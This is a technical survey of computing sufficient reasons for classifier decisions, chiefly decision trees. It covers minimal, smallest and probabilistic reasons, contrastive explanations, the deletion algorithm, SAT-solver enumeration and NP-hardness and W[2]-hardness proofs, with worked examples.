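# Computing sufficient reasons for decision trees and other classifiers: tractable restrictions and SAT-solver methods

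## What is being computed: sufficient reasons and their variants

A classifier is a function that assigns each input to one of a fixed number of classes, such as "approve" or "refuse" for a loan application. A sufficient reason for a decision is a set of facts about the input that guarantees the class, whatever the other facts about the input are. If "income under 20,000 and a past default" is a sufficient reason for a refusal, then changing the applicant's employer, address or age could not have led to an approval.

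Sufficient reasons belong to formal explainable AI, the study of how to explain classifiers' decisions with mathematical guarantees. Much of this work deals with decision trees, which people generally consider among the easiest classifiers to understand. Although it is easy to follow one input through a tree, it is hard to find the shortest sufficient reason, or a short reason that holds with, say, 95 per cent probability. The practical options for both tasks are trees whose structure makes the search easier or a general-purpose constraint solver.

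### Instances, completions and trees

Most of the theory assumes Boolean features, which take only the values 0 and 1, and two classes, also written 0 and 1. An instance is an input with a value for every feature. A partial instance leaves some features open, and its completions are the instances obtained by filling them in. A partial instance with k open features has 2^k completions.

A decision tree has a feature at each internal node, a branch for each value of that feature, and a class at each leaf. To classify an instance, one follows the branches that match its feature values from the root to a leaf, which gives the class. No feature occurs twice on the same path. The running example in this section is the function f = x1 OR (x2 AND x3), represented as a tree that tests x1, then x2, then x3.

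```
x1 = 1: class 1
x1 = 0: x2 = 0: class 0
        x2 = 1: x3 = 0: class 0
                x3 = 1: class 1
```

The instance to explain is (1,1,1), which gets class 1 at the first branch.

### Minimal and smallest reasons

*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) defines a sufficient reason for an instance as a partial instance that agrees with it and whose completions all get the same class as it does. The whole instance always qualifies, so the useful question is how much of it one can leave out. For f, there are eight sets of features to consider.

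| Features kept | Completions with class 1 | Sufficient reason? |
|---|---|---|
| none | 5 of 8 | no |
| x1 | 4 of 4 | yes, minimal and smallest |
| x2 | 3 of 4 | no |
| x3 | 3 of 4 | no |
| x1, x2 | 2 of 2 | yes, but x2 can go |
| x1, x3 | 2 of 2 | yes, but x3 can go |
| x2, x3 | 2 of 2 | yes, minimal |
| x1, x2, x3 | 1 of 1 | yes, but not minimal |

A sufficient reason is minimal if no feature can be dropped from it, and smallest if no other sufficient reason has fewer features. Every smallest reason is minimal, but the converse is false. For example, {x2, x3} is minimal because neither feature can be dropped, but it is not smallest because {x1} has fewer features. If x2 AND x3 is replaced with a conjunction of fifty features, a method that stops at the first minimal reason may return all fifty, even though {x1} is still sufficient.

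Real data are rarely Boolean. A decision tree only compares a numeric feature with the thresholds at its nodes, so the intervals between those thresholds can be treated as the feature's values. *Logic for Explainable AI* (Darwiche, 2023) does this for a tree over age and body mass index, which assigns the class "yes" to a person aged 42 with an index of 28. In terms of that person's own intervals, the only sufficient reason is the entire instance: aged 40 or over, with an index from 27 up to 30. If an explanation may use wider ranges, it is enough to be 18 or over with an index of at least 27, or 40 or over with an index of at least 25. A separate Boolean feature for each threshold (such as "aged at least 18") makes these statements expressible, but it also allows combinations that no person can have, such as being over 40 and under 18.

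### Reasons that hold with a given probability

A single stray completion is enough to disqualify a set of features, and many researchers find that too strict. Wäldchen and colleagues and Izza and colleagues proposed a relaxation in 2021, which Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2022), in *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees*, analyse for trees. Choose a threshold δ above 0 and at most 1. A partial instance that agrees with the instance is a δ-sufficient reason if

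(number of completions with the instance's class) / 2^(number of open features) ≥ δ.

When δ = 1, this is the ordinary definition. For f and (1,1,1), the empty set scores 5/8, since five of the eight inputs have class 1. Fixing x2 leaves four completions, of which only (0,1,0) has class 0, so {x2} scores 3/4. The set {x1} scores 1.

The fraction is a probability only if every completion is equally likely. This is seldom true of real features, so 3/4 does not estimate how often the class would hold among actual applicants. The threshold can also lead a program to return a weaker reason than necessary. At δ = 3/4, the sets {x1}, {x2} and {x3} are all smallest reasons, so a program may return {x2} even though {x1} is just as short and guarantees the class.

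A reason is minimal if no proper subset of it reaches the threshold. For exact reasons, it is enough to check this by dropping features one at a time. For δ below 1, a reason can pass that check without being minimal, because fixing an extra feature sometimes lowers the probability.

### Contrastive explanations

A sufficient reason explains why the classifier chose a class. Someone refused a loan may prefer to know why it didn't choose the other one. A contrastive explanation, which is a minimal set of features whose values can be changed to change the class, shows this. From (1,1,1), f drops to 0 only if x1 and at least one of x2 and x3 become 0, so the contrastive explanations are {x1, x2} and {x1, x3}. Changing x1 alone doesn't change the class, even though x1 = 1 is enough to guarantee it.

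Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020), in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, proved that the minimal sufficient reasons are exactly the minimal sets that share at least one feature with every contrastive explanation. The same holds with the two kinds of explanation swapped. This is because a set of features is insufficient exactly when changing only other features can flip the class, which means that some contrastive explanation contains no feature from the set. In the example, the sufficient reasons {x1} and {x2, x3} each share a feature with both contrastive explanations, {x1, x2} and {x1, x3}. Algorithms that list all the explanations of a decision rely on this relation.

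### Hard problems and SAT solvers

A problem is tractable if some algorithm solves it in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size. P is the class of tractable yes/no problems. NP is the class of yes/no problems for which an algorithm can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would provide one for every problem in NP, so NP-hard problems have no such algorithm unless P = NP. Finding a minimal reason in a decision tree is tractable, but Barceló and colleagues showed that finding a smallest one is NP-hard.

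Some NP-hard problems become manageable when some quantity k is small. Such a problem is fixed-parameter tractable if it can be solved in time polynomial in the input size n, multiplied by a factor that depends only on k. This can be much faster than a running time of n^k. With n = 100 and k = 10, 2^k × n is about 100,000 steps, while n^k is 10^20.

NP-hardness describes the worst case. Vidal and Ferry (2026) point out in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* that NP-hard problems can still be solvable in practice. They cite solvers for mixed-integer linear programs (optimisation problems with linear constraints and some whole-number variables), which have become three to six orders of magnitude faster since the early 2000s through better algorithms and faster hardware.

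SAT solvers are programs of the same spirit for pure logic. The input is a formula in conjunctive normal form (CNF), an AND of clauses in which each clause is an OR of variables or their negations. The output is either an assignment of true and false that satisfies the formula or the verdict that none exists. Take the two-clause formula

(NOT x1) AND (NOT x2 OR NOT x3),

which is true exactly when f gives class 0. A solver might return x1 = 0, x2 = 0, x3 = 1. Now add a third clause consisting of x1 alone. No assignment satisfies all three, which proves that no input with x1 = 1 has class 0, and hence that {x1} is a sufficient reason. Add x2 instead of x1, and the solver finds x1 = 0, x2 = 1, x3 = 0, a completion that disqualifies {x2}.

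### Why the length matters

A shorter reason covers more inputs, because each Boolean feature left out doubles the number covered. Of the eight inputs of f, {x1} covers four and {x2, x3} covers two.

The evidence that shorter explanations help people is thinner than the literature suggests. In the user study in *Explainable Distributed Constraint Optimization Problems* (2025), which dealt with meeting schedules rather than classifiers, participants strongly preferred the shorter of two explanations, and more so when the difference in length was greater, but this doesn't show that they understood it better. *The Dual Role of Abstracting over the Irrelevant in Symbolic Explanations* (Saribatur, Langer and Schmid, 2026) tested performance. In that study, 99 people read why certain flowers, mushrooms and cacti belonged to a class, then classified new specimens. Some explanations omitted details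 that made no difference across the specimens, and others merged values with the same effect, as in "water or mud". Merging raised accuracy. Omission alone did not raise it significantly, but people whose explanations had both treatments answered faster than those who saw full explanations or merging only. On this evidence, cutting irrelevant features saves readers effort but may do little for comprehension.

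### A guarantee compared with a score

Many popular explanation tools give scores instead of sets. The best known, SHAP, scores each feature by the average change in the classifier's expected output when the feature's value becomes known, taken over all orders of revealing the features. For f and (1,1,1), the scores are 5/24 for x1 and 1/12 each for x2 and x3, which is a sensible ranking.

The ranking can also be badly wrong. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) discusses a tree with two Boolean features and a numeric output. If x1 = 1, the output is 1. If x1 = 0, it is 3/2 when x2 = 1 and −1/2 when x2 = 0. At the instance (1,1), x1 alone fixes the output and x2 is irrelevant, but SHAP gives x1 a score of 0 and x2 a score of 1/4. The score for x1 is 0 because revealing x1 first raises the expected output from 3/4 to 1, revealing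 it after x2 lowers the expected output from 5/4 to 1, and the two changes cancel.

The arithmetic is correct, and the scores are defensible as a description of how the average moves, but a reader who takes 0 to mean "played no part" is mistaken. The problem also occurs beyond toy trees. On eleven datasets, Létoffé and colleagues compared SHAP's rankings of the top five features with rankings from a score built on sufficient reasons, which they checked against samples of inputs rather than every completion. Average agreement ranged from 0.84 for a small dataset of iris flowers to 0 for images of handwritten digits, where 1 means identical rankings.

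Other heuristic tools do return sets of features. Darwiche and Hirth (2020), in *On The Reasons Behind Decisions*, treat two of them, LIME and Anchor, as approximating sufficient reasons, and mention terms for two kinds of error. An optimistic answer leaves out a necessary feature, as {x2} would for f, and a pessimistic answer includes a superfluous one, as {x1, x2} would.

### Origins and names

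Two papers brought the idea into the explanation of classifiers in 2018. In *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers*, Shih, Choi and Darwiche (2018) converted probabilistic classifiers into decision diagrams that behave identically, then read off what they called prime-implicant explanations. A prime implicant of a formula is a conjunction that makes the formula true but stops doing so if any part is dropped. The prime implicants of f are x1 and (x2 AND x3). The diagrams can be exponentially large. In *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018) avoided building them by writing the classifier as a set of constraints and querying a solver, and they tested this on neural networks. They named the results after abduction, the inference from an observation to hypotheses that would account for it. In their 2020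 study, Barceló and colleagues then compared how hard such queries are for trees, linear models and neural networks.

"PI-explanation", "abductive explanation" (AXp) and "sufficient reason" all refer to the same idea, but authors disagree on whether it requires minimality. Darwiche and Hirth require a "sufficient reason" to be minimal, while Arenas and colleagues do not. Carbonnel, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Multivariate Decision Trees*, reserve "AXp" for minimal sets and call the rest "weak". Most papers call the smallest reason "minimum" or "cardinality-minimal", which is easy to misread as "minimal" or "subset-minimal".

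### What to settle before computing

Someone who wants an explanation must first decide whether it has to hold without exception. An explanation that supports a safety case or a legal challenge probably does. For a general impression of why a model made a decision, a δ-sufficient reason may be shorter and more useful, provided that it is acceptable to weight all completions equally. However, in decision trees even a minimal reason becomes hard to compute once δ can be less than 1.

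For exact reasons in a tree, the next decision is whether to compute a minimal reason or the smallest one. A minimal reason takes little computation to find and is often short enough. The smallest is worth computing with a solver when a person has to read the result, or when someone wants to claim that no shorter explanation exists.

One decision can have a great many minimal sufficient reasons, so it also matters how many of them a program returns. Darwiche and Hirth describe an applicant, Susan, whom a college's classifier admits. She passed the entrance exam, has a high grade average and comes from a rich town. Exam and grades together are a minimal sufficient reason for admitting her, and so are exam and home town. A program that returns only one reason may return the second, and Susan would wrongly conclude that she owed her place to her home town. An auditor who suspects bias needs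 the full list, because the decision depends on her town only if every minimal reason includes it.

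## Finding one minimal reason in a decision tree

The obvious way to explain a tree's decision is to list the tests on the instance's path. Those tests guarantee the class, so their features form a sufficient reason, but some of those features may be unnecessary. Carbonnel and colleagues illustrate this with the function κ = NOT x1 OR (x2 AND (NOT x3 OR x4)) and the following tree.

```
x1 = 0: class 1
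x1 = 1: x2 = 0: class 0
        x2 = 1: x3 = 0: class 1
                x3 = 1: x4 = 0: class 0
                        x4 = 1: class 1
```

The instance (1,1,1,1) reaches the last leaf after the tree tests all four features. Yet {x2, x4} is sufficient, because κ is 1 whenever x2 and x4 are both 1, so the other two features are superfluous. A simple procedure removes such features in polynomial time for any ordinary decision tree, in which each node tests a single feature.

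### Difference sets

The procedure depends on the opposite leaves, meaning those the instance must not reach because their class differs from the class to be explained. The difference set of an opposite leaf consists of the features on its path whose required value differs from the instance's value.

The tree for κ has two opposite leaves. One requires x1 = 1 and x2 = 0. The instance (1,1,1,1) differs from these values only in x2, so the leaf's difference set is {x2}. The other leaf requires x1 = x2 = x3 = 1 and x4 = 0, so its difference set is {x4}.

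A set of features is a sufficient reason exactly when it contains at least one feature from the difference set of every opposite leaf. If the set contains such a feature for a given leaf, every completion keeps the instance's value for that feature, which differs from the value required to reach the leaf, so no completion reaches it. When this holds for every opposite leaf, all completions get the right class. If the set instead contains nothing from the difference set of some opposite leaf, any feature it fixes on that leaf's path already has the required value. Giving the other features on the path their required values produces a completion that reaches the leaf and gets the wrong class.

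For κ, a sufficient reason must therefore contain both x2 and x4, and {x2, x4} is the only minimal one. The function f = x1 OR (x2 AND x3) from the previous section has two minimal sufficient reasons for the instance (1,1,1). One opposite leaf requires x1 = 0 and x2 = 0, and the other requires x1 = 0, x2 = 1 and x3 = 0. The difference sets are therefore {x1, x2} and {x1, x3}, and the minimal sufficient reasons are {x1} and {x2, x3}.

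These two difference sets are also the contrastive explanations of f. Changing exactly the features in a difference set takes the instance to an opposite leaf. Any change that alters the class must also lead to an opposite leaf, so it must include that leaf's difference set. The contrastive explanations are therefore the difference sets that contain no smaller difference set. *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* (Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2022) analyses a tree that classifies tic-tac-toe boards. For one instance, the tree's difference sets are {x3}, {x5} and {x2, x5}. The last contains {x5}, so only {x3} and {x5} are contrastive explanations. The only minimal reason is {x3, x5}, although the path tests five features.

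A hitting set for a collection of sets is a set that shares an element with every set in the collection. For any classifier, the minimal sufficient reasons are the minimal hitting sets of the contrastive explanations. Trees are special because they have few contrastive explanations, at most one per opposite leaf, and a program can list them all in polynomial time.

Features with many values need only a small adjustment. A path may test a numeric feature several times, and together these tests restrict the feature to a range of values. The feature belongs to the difference set if the instance's value lies outside that range.

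### Checking a set in one walk

A program can check whether a set of features is sufficient by walking the tree from the root, without writing out any difference sets. At a node whose feature is in the set, it follows the instance's branch. At any other node, it follows every branch. The set is sufficient if and only if the program never reaches an opposite leaf.

The set {x2} is insufficient for κ. Because x1 is open, the walk follows both branches at the root. One ends in class 1, and the other leads to x2, where the walk follows only the branch for x2 = 1. Since x3 and x4 are also open, the walk then reaches the leaf for x4 = 0, which has class 0. The completion (1,1,1,0) ends at this leaf.

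The walk visits each node at most once, so the check takes time linear in the size of the tree. Arenas and colleagues credit this result to a 2021 paper by Audemard and co-authors.

Some tree-learning programs produce paths that no input can follow, such as one that requires an age both over 40 and under 18. Izza and colleagues point to two published trees with contradictory paths. The walk would treat the leaf at the end of such a path as reachable and could reject a sufficient set. Removing these paths first prevents this error and also takes linear time.

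### Deleting features one at a time

With this check, finding a minimal reason is straightforward:

1. Start with the set of all features, which is always sufficient.
2. Take the next feature, in any order, and check whether the set is still sufficient without it.
3. If it is, remove the feature for good. Otherwise, keep the feature for good.
4. Return the set once every feature has had its turn.

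For κ and (1,1,1,1), with the features in numerical order, the run looks like this.

| Feature | Set without it | Can a completion get class 0? | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | x2, x3, x4 | no | remove x1 |
| x2 | x3, x4 | yes, (1,0,1,1) | keep x2 |
| x3 | x2, x4 | no | remove x3 |
| x4 | x2 | yes, (1,1,1,0) | keep x4 |

The algorithm is correct because sufficiency is monotone. Adding features to a sufficient reason leaves fewer completions, so the result is still sufficient. The final set is sufficient because the algorithm removes a feature only if the remaining features are sufficient. The final set is also minimal. The algorithm kept each feature in it because the set at that step was insufficient without that feature. Later steps only removed features, which cannot make an insufficient set sufficient. Removing one or more features from the final set therefore always leaves an insufficient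 set.

For n features the algorithm makes n checks, so the time is at most proportional to n times the size of the tree. Arenas and colleagues present a version that goes back to the first feature after every removal, which may take about n²/4 checks. A single pass is enough, because a feature that cannot be removed at one step cannot be removed at any later step.

The argument relies on monotonicity, which holds for exact sufficient reasons with any classifier. It fails for δ-sufficient reasons with δ below 1, as Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues (2022) note in *Provably Precise, Succinct and Efficient Explanations for Decision Trees*. For random forests, no fast check is available, so programs run the same loop with a solver call instead of the tree walk.

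A common shortcut is to start with the features on the instance's path, which reduces the number of checks to the length of the path. The explanation can also be made more general by using the ranges from the path instead of the instance's exact values. Izza and colleagues discuss a published tree for a dataset on reoffending, and a person aged 20 with two prior offences and no juvenile crimes. The number of priors and the age are sufficient for the tree's prediction. With the ranges, the explanation becomes "two or three priors and aged 25 or under", which applies to many more people.

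However, the shortcut cannot find a reason that uses features off the path. In the tree for f, the path of (1,1,1) tests only x1, so the shortcut never returns the reason {x2, x3}. Izza and colleagues regard path-based reasons as the ones of interest because those reasons explain why the tree sent the instance where it did. That is reasonable if the goal is to explain the tree itself, but it can mislead someone who wants to know everything that would have guaranteed the decision.

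The walk can also be written as a Horn formula, a CNF formula whose clauses each contain at most one unnegated variable. In the version by Izza and colleagues, each feature has a variable that is true if the feature is open, and each node has a variable that is true if the walk reaches it. One clause makes the root true. If a node is true, the child on the instance's branch is also true, and if the node's feature is open, all its children are true. Opposite leaves must be false. A minimal reason then corresponds to a set of open features that causes no contradiction, but would if any other feature were opened.

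Programs can decide Horn formulas in linear time, so this method also takes polynomial time. It was faster than walking the tree on 44 of 62 trees from one learning program and 41 of 62 from another, but the difference hardly matters in practice because walking the tree averaged about 50 milliseconds or less per explanation on each of the 30 datasets the paper lists. The formula's more important advantage is that it can include extra rules about which inputs are possible, as long as these are also Horn clauses.

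### Why the order matters

The algorithm returns a minimal reason, but which one depends on the order in which it tries to remove features. For example, suppose the function is x1 OR (x2 AND ... AND xn) and every feature of the instance is 1. A tree that tests the features in numerical order has n−1 opposite leaves, with the difference sets {x1, x2}, {x1, x3}, ..., {x1, xn}. If the algorithm tries to remove x1 first, it succeeds, because the other features together are sufficient. It then cannot remove any of the others, so it returns n−1 features even though x1 alone is sufficient.

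In this example, the algorithm misses {x1} only if it tries to remove x1 first. If it starts with any other feature, it removes that feature, must then keep x1, and removes everything else. With a random order, it therefore finds {x1} with probability (n−1)/n. Running the algorithm with several random orders and keeping the shortest result improves the chance of finding a short reason with little extra computation, but it does not guarantee the smallest one.

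The user can also influence which minimal reason is found by choosing the order. Any minimal reason can be obtained by putting the features outside it first. A user who prefers to leave certain features out of the explanation, perhaps because the reader won't understand them, can put those features first.

### How redundant paths are in practice

Izza and colleagues measured how often a path is redundant, meaning that some of its features are superfluous and so the full set is not a minimal reason. They trained trees on 67 public datasets with two programs, IAI and ITI. IAI aims to produce interpretable trees, and they limited its trees to a depth of six. ITI tends to grow deeper trees.

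| Average per tree | IAI | ITI |
|---|---|---|
| Redundant paths | 32.1% | 46.9% |
| Possible inputs that follow a redundant path | 20.1% | 37.7% |
| Time to train the tree | 70 s | 0.1 s |
| Time to remove the redundancy | 0.06 s | 0.29 s |

The averages hide large differences between datasets. With IAI, 86 per cent of the paths were redundant for a car evaluation dataset, but none of the 61 paths were redundant for a handwritten digit dataset. The number of classes probably contributes to this difference. With ten digits, most leaves are opposite leaves, so a reason has more difference sets to hit. The second row of the table weights all possible inputs equally, so it does not show how many real cases would get an overlong explanation.

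The reductions can be large in deep trees. In a tree for a thyroid dataset, one path with 40 tests had minimal reasons of five or six features. Part of that reduction must come from repeated tests of the same numeric feature, which are common in ITI's trees.

Better learning algorithms do not solve the problem. In four published trees from programs that search for optimal sparse trees, between 55 and 75 per cent of the paths were redundant. For some functions redundancy is unavoidable. Any tree for x1 OR x2 OR ... OR xm must keep testing features until one is 1 or all are known to be 0, so it has a path on which the first m−1 features tested are 0 and the last is 1. That path has m tests, but the last one alone is sufficient.

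Izza and colleagues conclude that decision trees should not count as interpretable if interpretability means short explanations. Their averages also support a milder view, because with both programs most paths were already minimal and shortening the others took a fraction of a second.

### Listing all the minimal reasons

A single decision can have exponentially many minimal reasons. *Efficient & Correct Predictive Equivalence for Decision Trees* (Marques-Silva and Ignatiev, 2025) cites a 2022 proof of this by Audemard and co-authors and gives another construction. It has 2r+1 features, of which all but the last form r pairs, and a tree with 6r+3 nodes. At the instance where every feature is 1, the class changes if the last feature changes or if both features in some pair change. A minimal reason must therefore contain the last feature and exactly one feature from each pair, so there are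 2^r minimal reasons. With r = 200, the tree has 1,203 nodes and the decision has about 10^60 minimal reasons, but finding one took only 1.71 seconds.

The number of minimal reasons is often manageable in trees learned from data. Izza and colleagues found between 1 and 39 per path for 18 paths in six deep trees. They counted only reasons made of features on the path, so the full numbers may be higher.

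To list the reasons, a program first computes the contrastive explanations and then uses a SAT solver to find hitting sets. The formula has a variable p_i for each feature, which is true if the feature belongs to the reason. For f and (1,1,1), the contrastive explanations give the formula

(p1 OR p2) AND (p1 OR p3).

Suppose the solver returns the assignment that makes all three variables true. The deletion algorithm shrinks the corresponding set, {x1, x2, x3}, to a minimal reason, say {x1}. The program records it and adds the clause (NOT p1), which rules out every set that contains x1. The formula now forces p2 and p3 to be true, which gives {x2, x3}, and the program adds (NOT p2 OR NOT p3). No assignment satisfies the new formula, so the list is complete. The method needs one solver call for each reason and a last one to confirm that there are no more.

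Some questions about a single feature can be answered without listing the minimal reasons. For example, an auditor may want to know whether an applicant's home town played a part in a decision. The town is in every minimal reason exactly when all the other features together are insufficient, which can be checked in one walk through the tree. It is in at least one minimal reason exactly when it is in at least one contrastive explanation, and those are quick to compute. Both checks take polynomial time, even if the decision has 10^60 minimal reasons.

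### Different trees for the same function

Two trees are predictively equivalent if they give every input the same class. The following tree also computes f, but it tests x2 first.

```
x2 = 0: x1 = 0: class 0
        x1 = 1: class 1
x2 = 1: x3 = 1: class 1
        x3 = 0: x1 = 0: class 0
                x1 = 1: class 1
```

The instance (1,1,1) now follows a path that tests x2 and x3, whereas its path in the original tree tests only x1. The two paths therefore give explanations with no feature in common for the same decision by the same function. The sufficient reasons are the same in both trees, because their definition depends only on the classes of the completions, not on how a tree computes them. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev also prove the converse: two classifiers with the same minimal reasons for each class are equivalent.

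This affects where the deletion algorithm should start. If it starts with all the features and tries to remove them in the same order, it returns the same reason for equivalent trees. If it starts with only the features on the path, it returns {x1} for one tree and {x2, x3} for the other.

McTavish and co-authors, whose work Marques-Silva and Ignatiev discuss, report that equivalent trees are common among the near-optimal trees for a dataset. Researchers study near-optimal trees to see which features matter across many good models, and counting equivalent trees separately distorts the result. To detect duplicates, McTavish and co-authors use the Quine–McCluskey method to convert each tree into a smallest possible OR of ANDs. They also use the converted formula to find explanations and to classify inputs with missing values.

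The conversion can be very slow because it begins by generating all the prime implicants. On the trees with paired features, it took 2,789 seconds for 39 nodes, and Marques-Silva and Ignatiev stopped it after 150,000 seconds for 45 nodes. They propose comparing the trees directly. Their algorithm pairs each path in one tree with every path in the other that ends in a different class, and checks whether some input can follow both. If so, the trees disagree on that input; otherwise they are equivalent. This took 3.7 seconds for trees with 1,203 nodes and 469 seconds for trees with 6,003. They chose these trees to be especially hard for the older method, so the gap may be much smaller on ordinary trees, but their algorithm runs in polynomial time on every tree.

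They also question whether the conversion is reliable, because a function can have several smallest formulas, and a program that compares formulas might report equivalent trees as different. McTavish and co-authors avoid this by sorting the input and requiring the program to make the same choices on every run, and their proof holds under those conditions. The remaining objection is that nobody has formally verified that the software meets these conditions, which aren't needed when the paths are compared directly.

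## Why the smallest reason and the probabilistic reason are hard to find

The deletion algorithm can miss the smallest reason, and for δ below 1 its result may not be minimal. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm always finds a smallest reason, and none always finds a minimal δ-sufficient reason when δ is part of the input.

### Writing a graph problem into a tree

Hardness proofs deal with yes/no questions, in this case whether, for a given tree, instance and number k, some sufficient reason has at most k features. This problem is in NP because one walk through the tree is enough to check any proposed set of features. Barceló and colleagues proved that it is also NP-hard.

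A smallest reason is a smallest hitting set of the difference sets. Finding a smallest hitting set is NP-hard for arbitrary collections of sets, but this doesn't prove that finding a smallest reason is hard, because the difference sets of a tree might always form an easy collection. A proof has to take a hard problem and build a tree of reasonable size whose difference sets reproduce it.

Barceló and colleagues start from dominating sets in directed graphs. A directed graph is a set of vertices with arrows between some of them. A dominating set is a group of vertices such that every vertex outside the group receives an arrow from a vertex inside it. Deciding whether a graph has a dominating set of at most k vertices is NP-hard, even if the graph is acyclic, meaning that no route along the arrows returns to its starting point.

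For example, let the vertices be 1, 2, 3 and 4, with arrows from 1 to 2, 1 to 3, 2 to 4 and 3 to 4. Vertex 1 receives no arrow, so every dominating set contains it. It dominates 2 and 3, and one more vertex (2, 3 or 4) is needed to dominate 4. The smallest dominating sets therefore have two vertices.

The tree has one feature per vertex, and the instance to explain has the value 1 everywhere. The construction has three steps:

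1. Number the vertices so that every arrow goes from a lower number to a higher one. This is possible because the graph is acyclic.
2. Test the features in a chain, from the highest number to the lowest. The value 1 leads to the next feature, and after the last feature to class 1.
3. Where a feature on the chain has the value 0, attach a subtree that tests the vertices with an arrow to this one. It gives class 1 if any of them has the value 1, and class 0 otherwise.

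For the example, this gives the following tree.

```
x4 = 0: x2 = 1: class 1
        x2 = 0: x3 = 1: class 1
                x3 = 0: class 0
x4 = 1: x3 = 0: x1 = 1: class 1
                x1 = 0: class 0
        x3 = 1: x2 = 0: x1 = 1: class 1
                        x1 = 0: class 0
                x2 = 1: x1 = 1: class 1
                        x1 = 0: class 0
```

There is one opposite leaf for each vertex.

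| Vertex | Values the opposite leaf requires | Difference set |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | x4 = x3 = x2 = 1, x1 = 0 | {x1} |
| 2 | x4 = x3 = 1, x2 = x1 = 0 | {x1, x2} |
| 3 | x4 = 1, x3 = x1 = 0 | {x1, x3} |
| 4 | x4 = x2 = x3 = 0 | {x2, x3, x4} |

Each difference set consists of a vertex and the vertices with an arrow to it. A set of features therefore hits all the difference sets exactly when the corresponding vertices form a dominating set. The tree has one internal node per vertex and one per arrow, so a program can build it quickly. A polynomial-time algorithm that finds the smallest reason in every tree would also solve the dominating set problem, and with it every problem in NP.

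The numbering also ensures that no feature occurs twice on a path. A path that leaves the chain at vertex i has tested only features numbered i or higher, and the subtree it enters tests only lower-numbered ones.

### Keeping auxiliary features out of the explanation

Every feature in this tree stands for a vertex. Many other reductions need auxiliary features, which have no counterpart in the original problem. The instance also assigns values to these auxiliary features, so an explanation might fix those values and avoid the hard part.

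Suppose we tried to encode a collection of 1,024 sets by putting ten auxiliary features in a balanced tree at the top, so that their values select one of the sets. The subtree below each selection gives class 1 if any member of the selected set has the value 1. An explanation could then fix the ten auxiliary features and one member of the selected set, and these eleven features would be sufficient however large the smallest hitting set is.

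A chain of auxiliary features, one for each set, avoids this problem. The value 1 leads to the next auxiliary feature, or to class 1 after the last one, and the value 0 leads to the subtree for that set. The instance again has the value 1 for every feature. Each difference set now consists of one original set plus its auxiliary feature. Fixing an auxiliary feature hits only that difference set, and any member of the original set would hit it too. We can therefore replace each auxiliary feature in a reason with a member of its original set without making the reason longer, so the smallest reason is exactly as large as the smallest hitting set.

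*ExplAIner* (2026), a paper on a query language for explanations, proves that it is hard even to decide whether a given reason is the smallest. The reduction adds k+1 features to a tree so that fixing all of them guarantees the class, for example by giving class 1 if all the new features are 1 and otherwise continuing with the old tree. A reason with at most k features leaves at least one new feature open, so some completions reach the old tree, and the reason must be sufficient there. The k+1 new features are therefore a smallest reason exactly when the old tree has no reason with k features or fewer. A user can quickly check that a given reason is sufficient, but has no quick general way to check that no shorter one exists.

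### Why short explanations are also hard to find

Small values of k matter in practice because people mostly want explanations with few features. For any fixed k, a program can check every set of k features in polynomial time, but the number of sets grows roughly as n^k, where n is the total number of features. With 100 features, there are 161,700 sets of three, about 75 million sets of five and about 17 trillion sets of ten.

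A fixed-parameter algorithm would be much better, because the exponent of n would not depend on k. Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues (2024) prove in *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* that finding a smallest reason is W[2]-hard when the parameter is the explanation's size, even if every path of the tree tests the features in the same order. This is strong evidence that no fixed-parameter algorithm exists.

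W[2] belongs to a series of classes, W[1], W[2] and so on, each containing the one before. All of them contain the fixed-parameter tractable problems, and researchers believe that all of them also contain harder ones. If a W[2]-hard problem had a fixed-parameter algorithm, so would every problem in W[2]. W[2]-hardness is therefore evidence against a fixed-parameter algorithm, just as NP-hardness is evidence against a polynomial-time one, but it relies on a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP.

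Ordyniak and colleagues reduce from the hitting set problem, which is W[2]-hard in the size of the hitting set. Through the chain of auxiliary features described above, a hitting set of size k corresponds to a reason of size k, so a fast algorithm for finding short reasons would also find small hitting sets quickly.

### Why deletion fails for probabilities

Checking whether a set of features is a δ-sufficient reason for a tree's decision is easy, but choosing which sets to check is hard. If a leaf agrees with the fixed features and its path tests u features that are not fixed, a random completion reaches it with probability 1/2^u. Adding these probabilities over all such leaves with the class being explained gives the exact probability that a random completion gets that class.

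Arenas and colleagues give an example with three features. The function is 0 when exactly two features are 1, and 1 otherwise. The instance is (1,1,1), which has class 1.

| Features fixed | Completions with class 1 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| none | 5 of 8 | 5/8 |
| any one | 2 of 4 | 1/2 |
| any two | 1 of 2 | 1/2 |
| all three | 1 of 1 | 1 |

Let δ = 5/8. The deletion algorithm starts with all three features. Removing any one of them lowers the score to 1/2, which is below the threshold, so the algorithm keeps all three and stops. But the empty set scores 5/8 and is the only minimal reason. To find it, the algorithm would have to remove all three features at once.

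Starting with the empty set and adding features doesn't solve the problem. If δ = 3/4, only the full set qualifies, but the first feature added lowers the score and the second leaves it unchanged. A program that adds features only when they raise the score would therefore stay at the empty set.

Deletion still returns a δ-sufficient reason, but proving that it is minimal would require ruling out every proper subset, of which there are about a billion for a set of 30 features.

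### The smallest δ-sufficient reason

Arenas and colleagues proved that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm finds a smallest δ-sufficient reason in every tree, for any fixed δ in (0, 1], so lowering the threshold to 0.9 or 0.5 doesn't make the problem tractable. Their proof reduces a question about exact reasons in a tree T to one about δ-sufficient reasons in a larger tree. For δ = 5/8, the core of the larger tree looks like this.

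```
b1 = 1: copy of T
b1 = 0: b2 = 1: class 0
        b2 = 0: b3 = 1: copy of T
                b3 = 0: class 0
```

If b1, b2 and b3 are open, a random completion reaches a copy of T with probability 1/2 + 1/8 = 5/8. Suppose T assigns class 1 to its instance. Then a set of features that is sufficient for T scores exactly 5/8 in the larger tree, and an insufficient set scores less.

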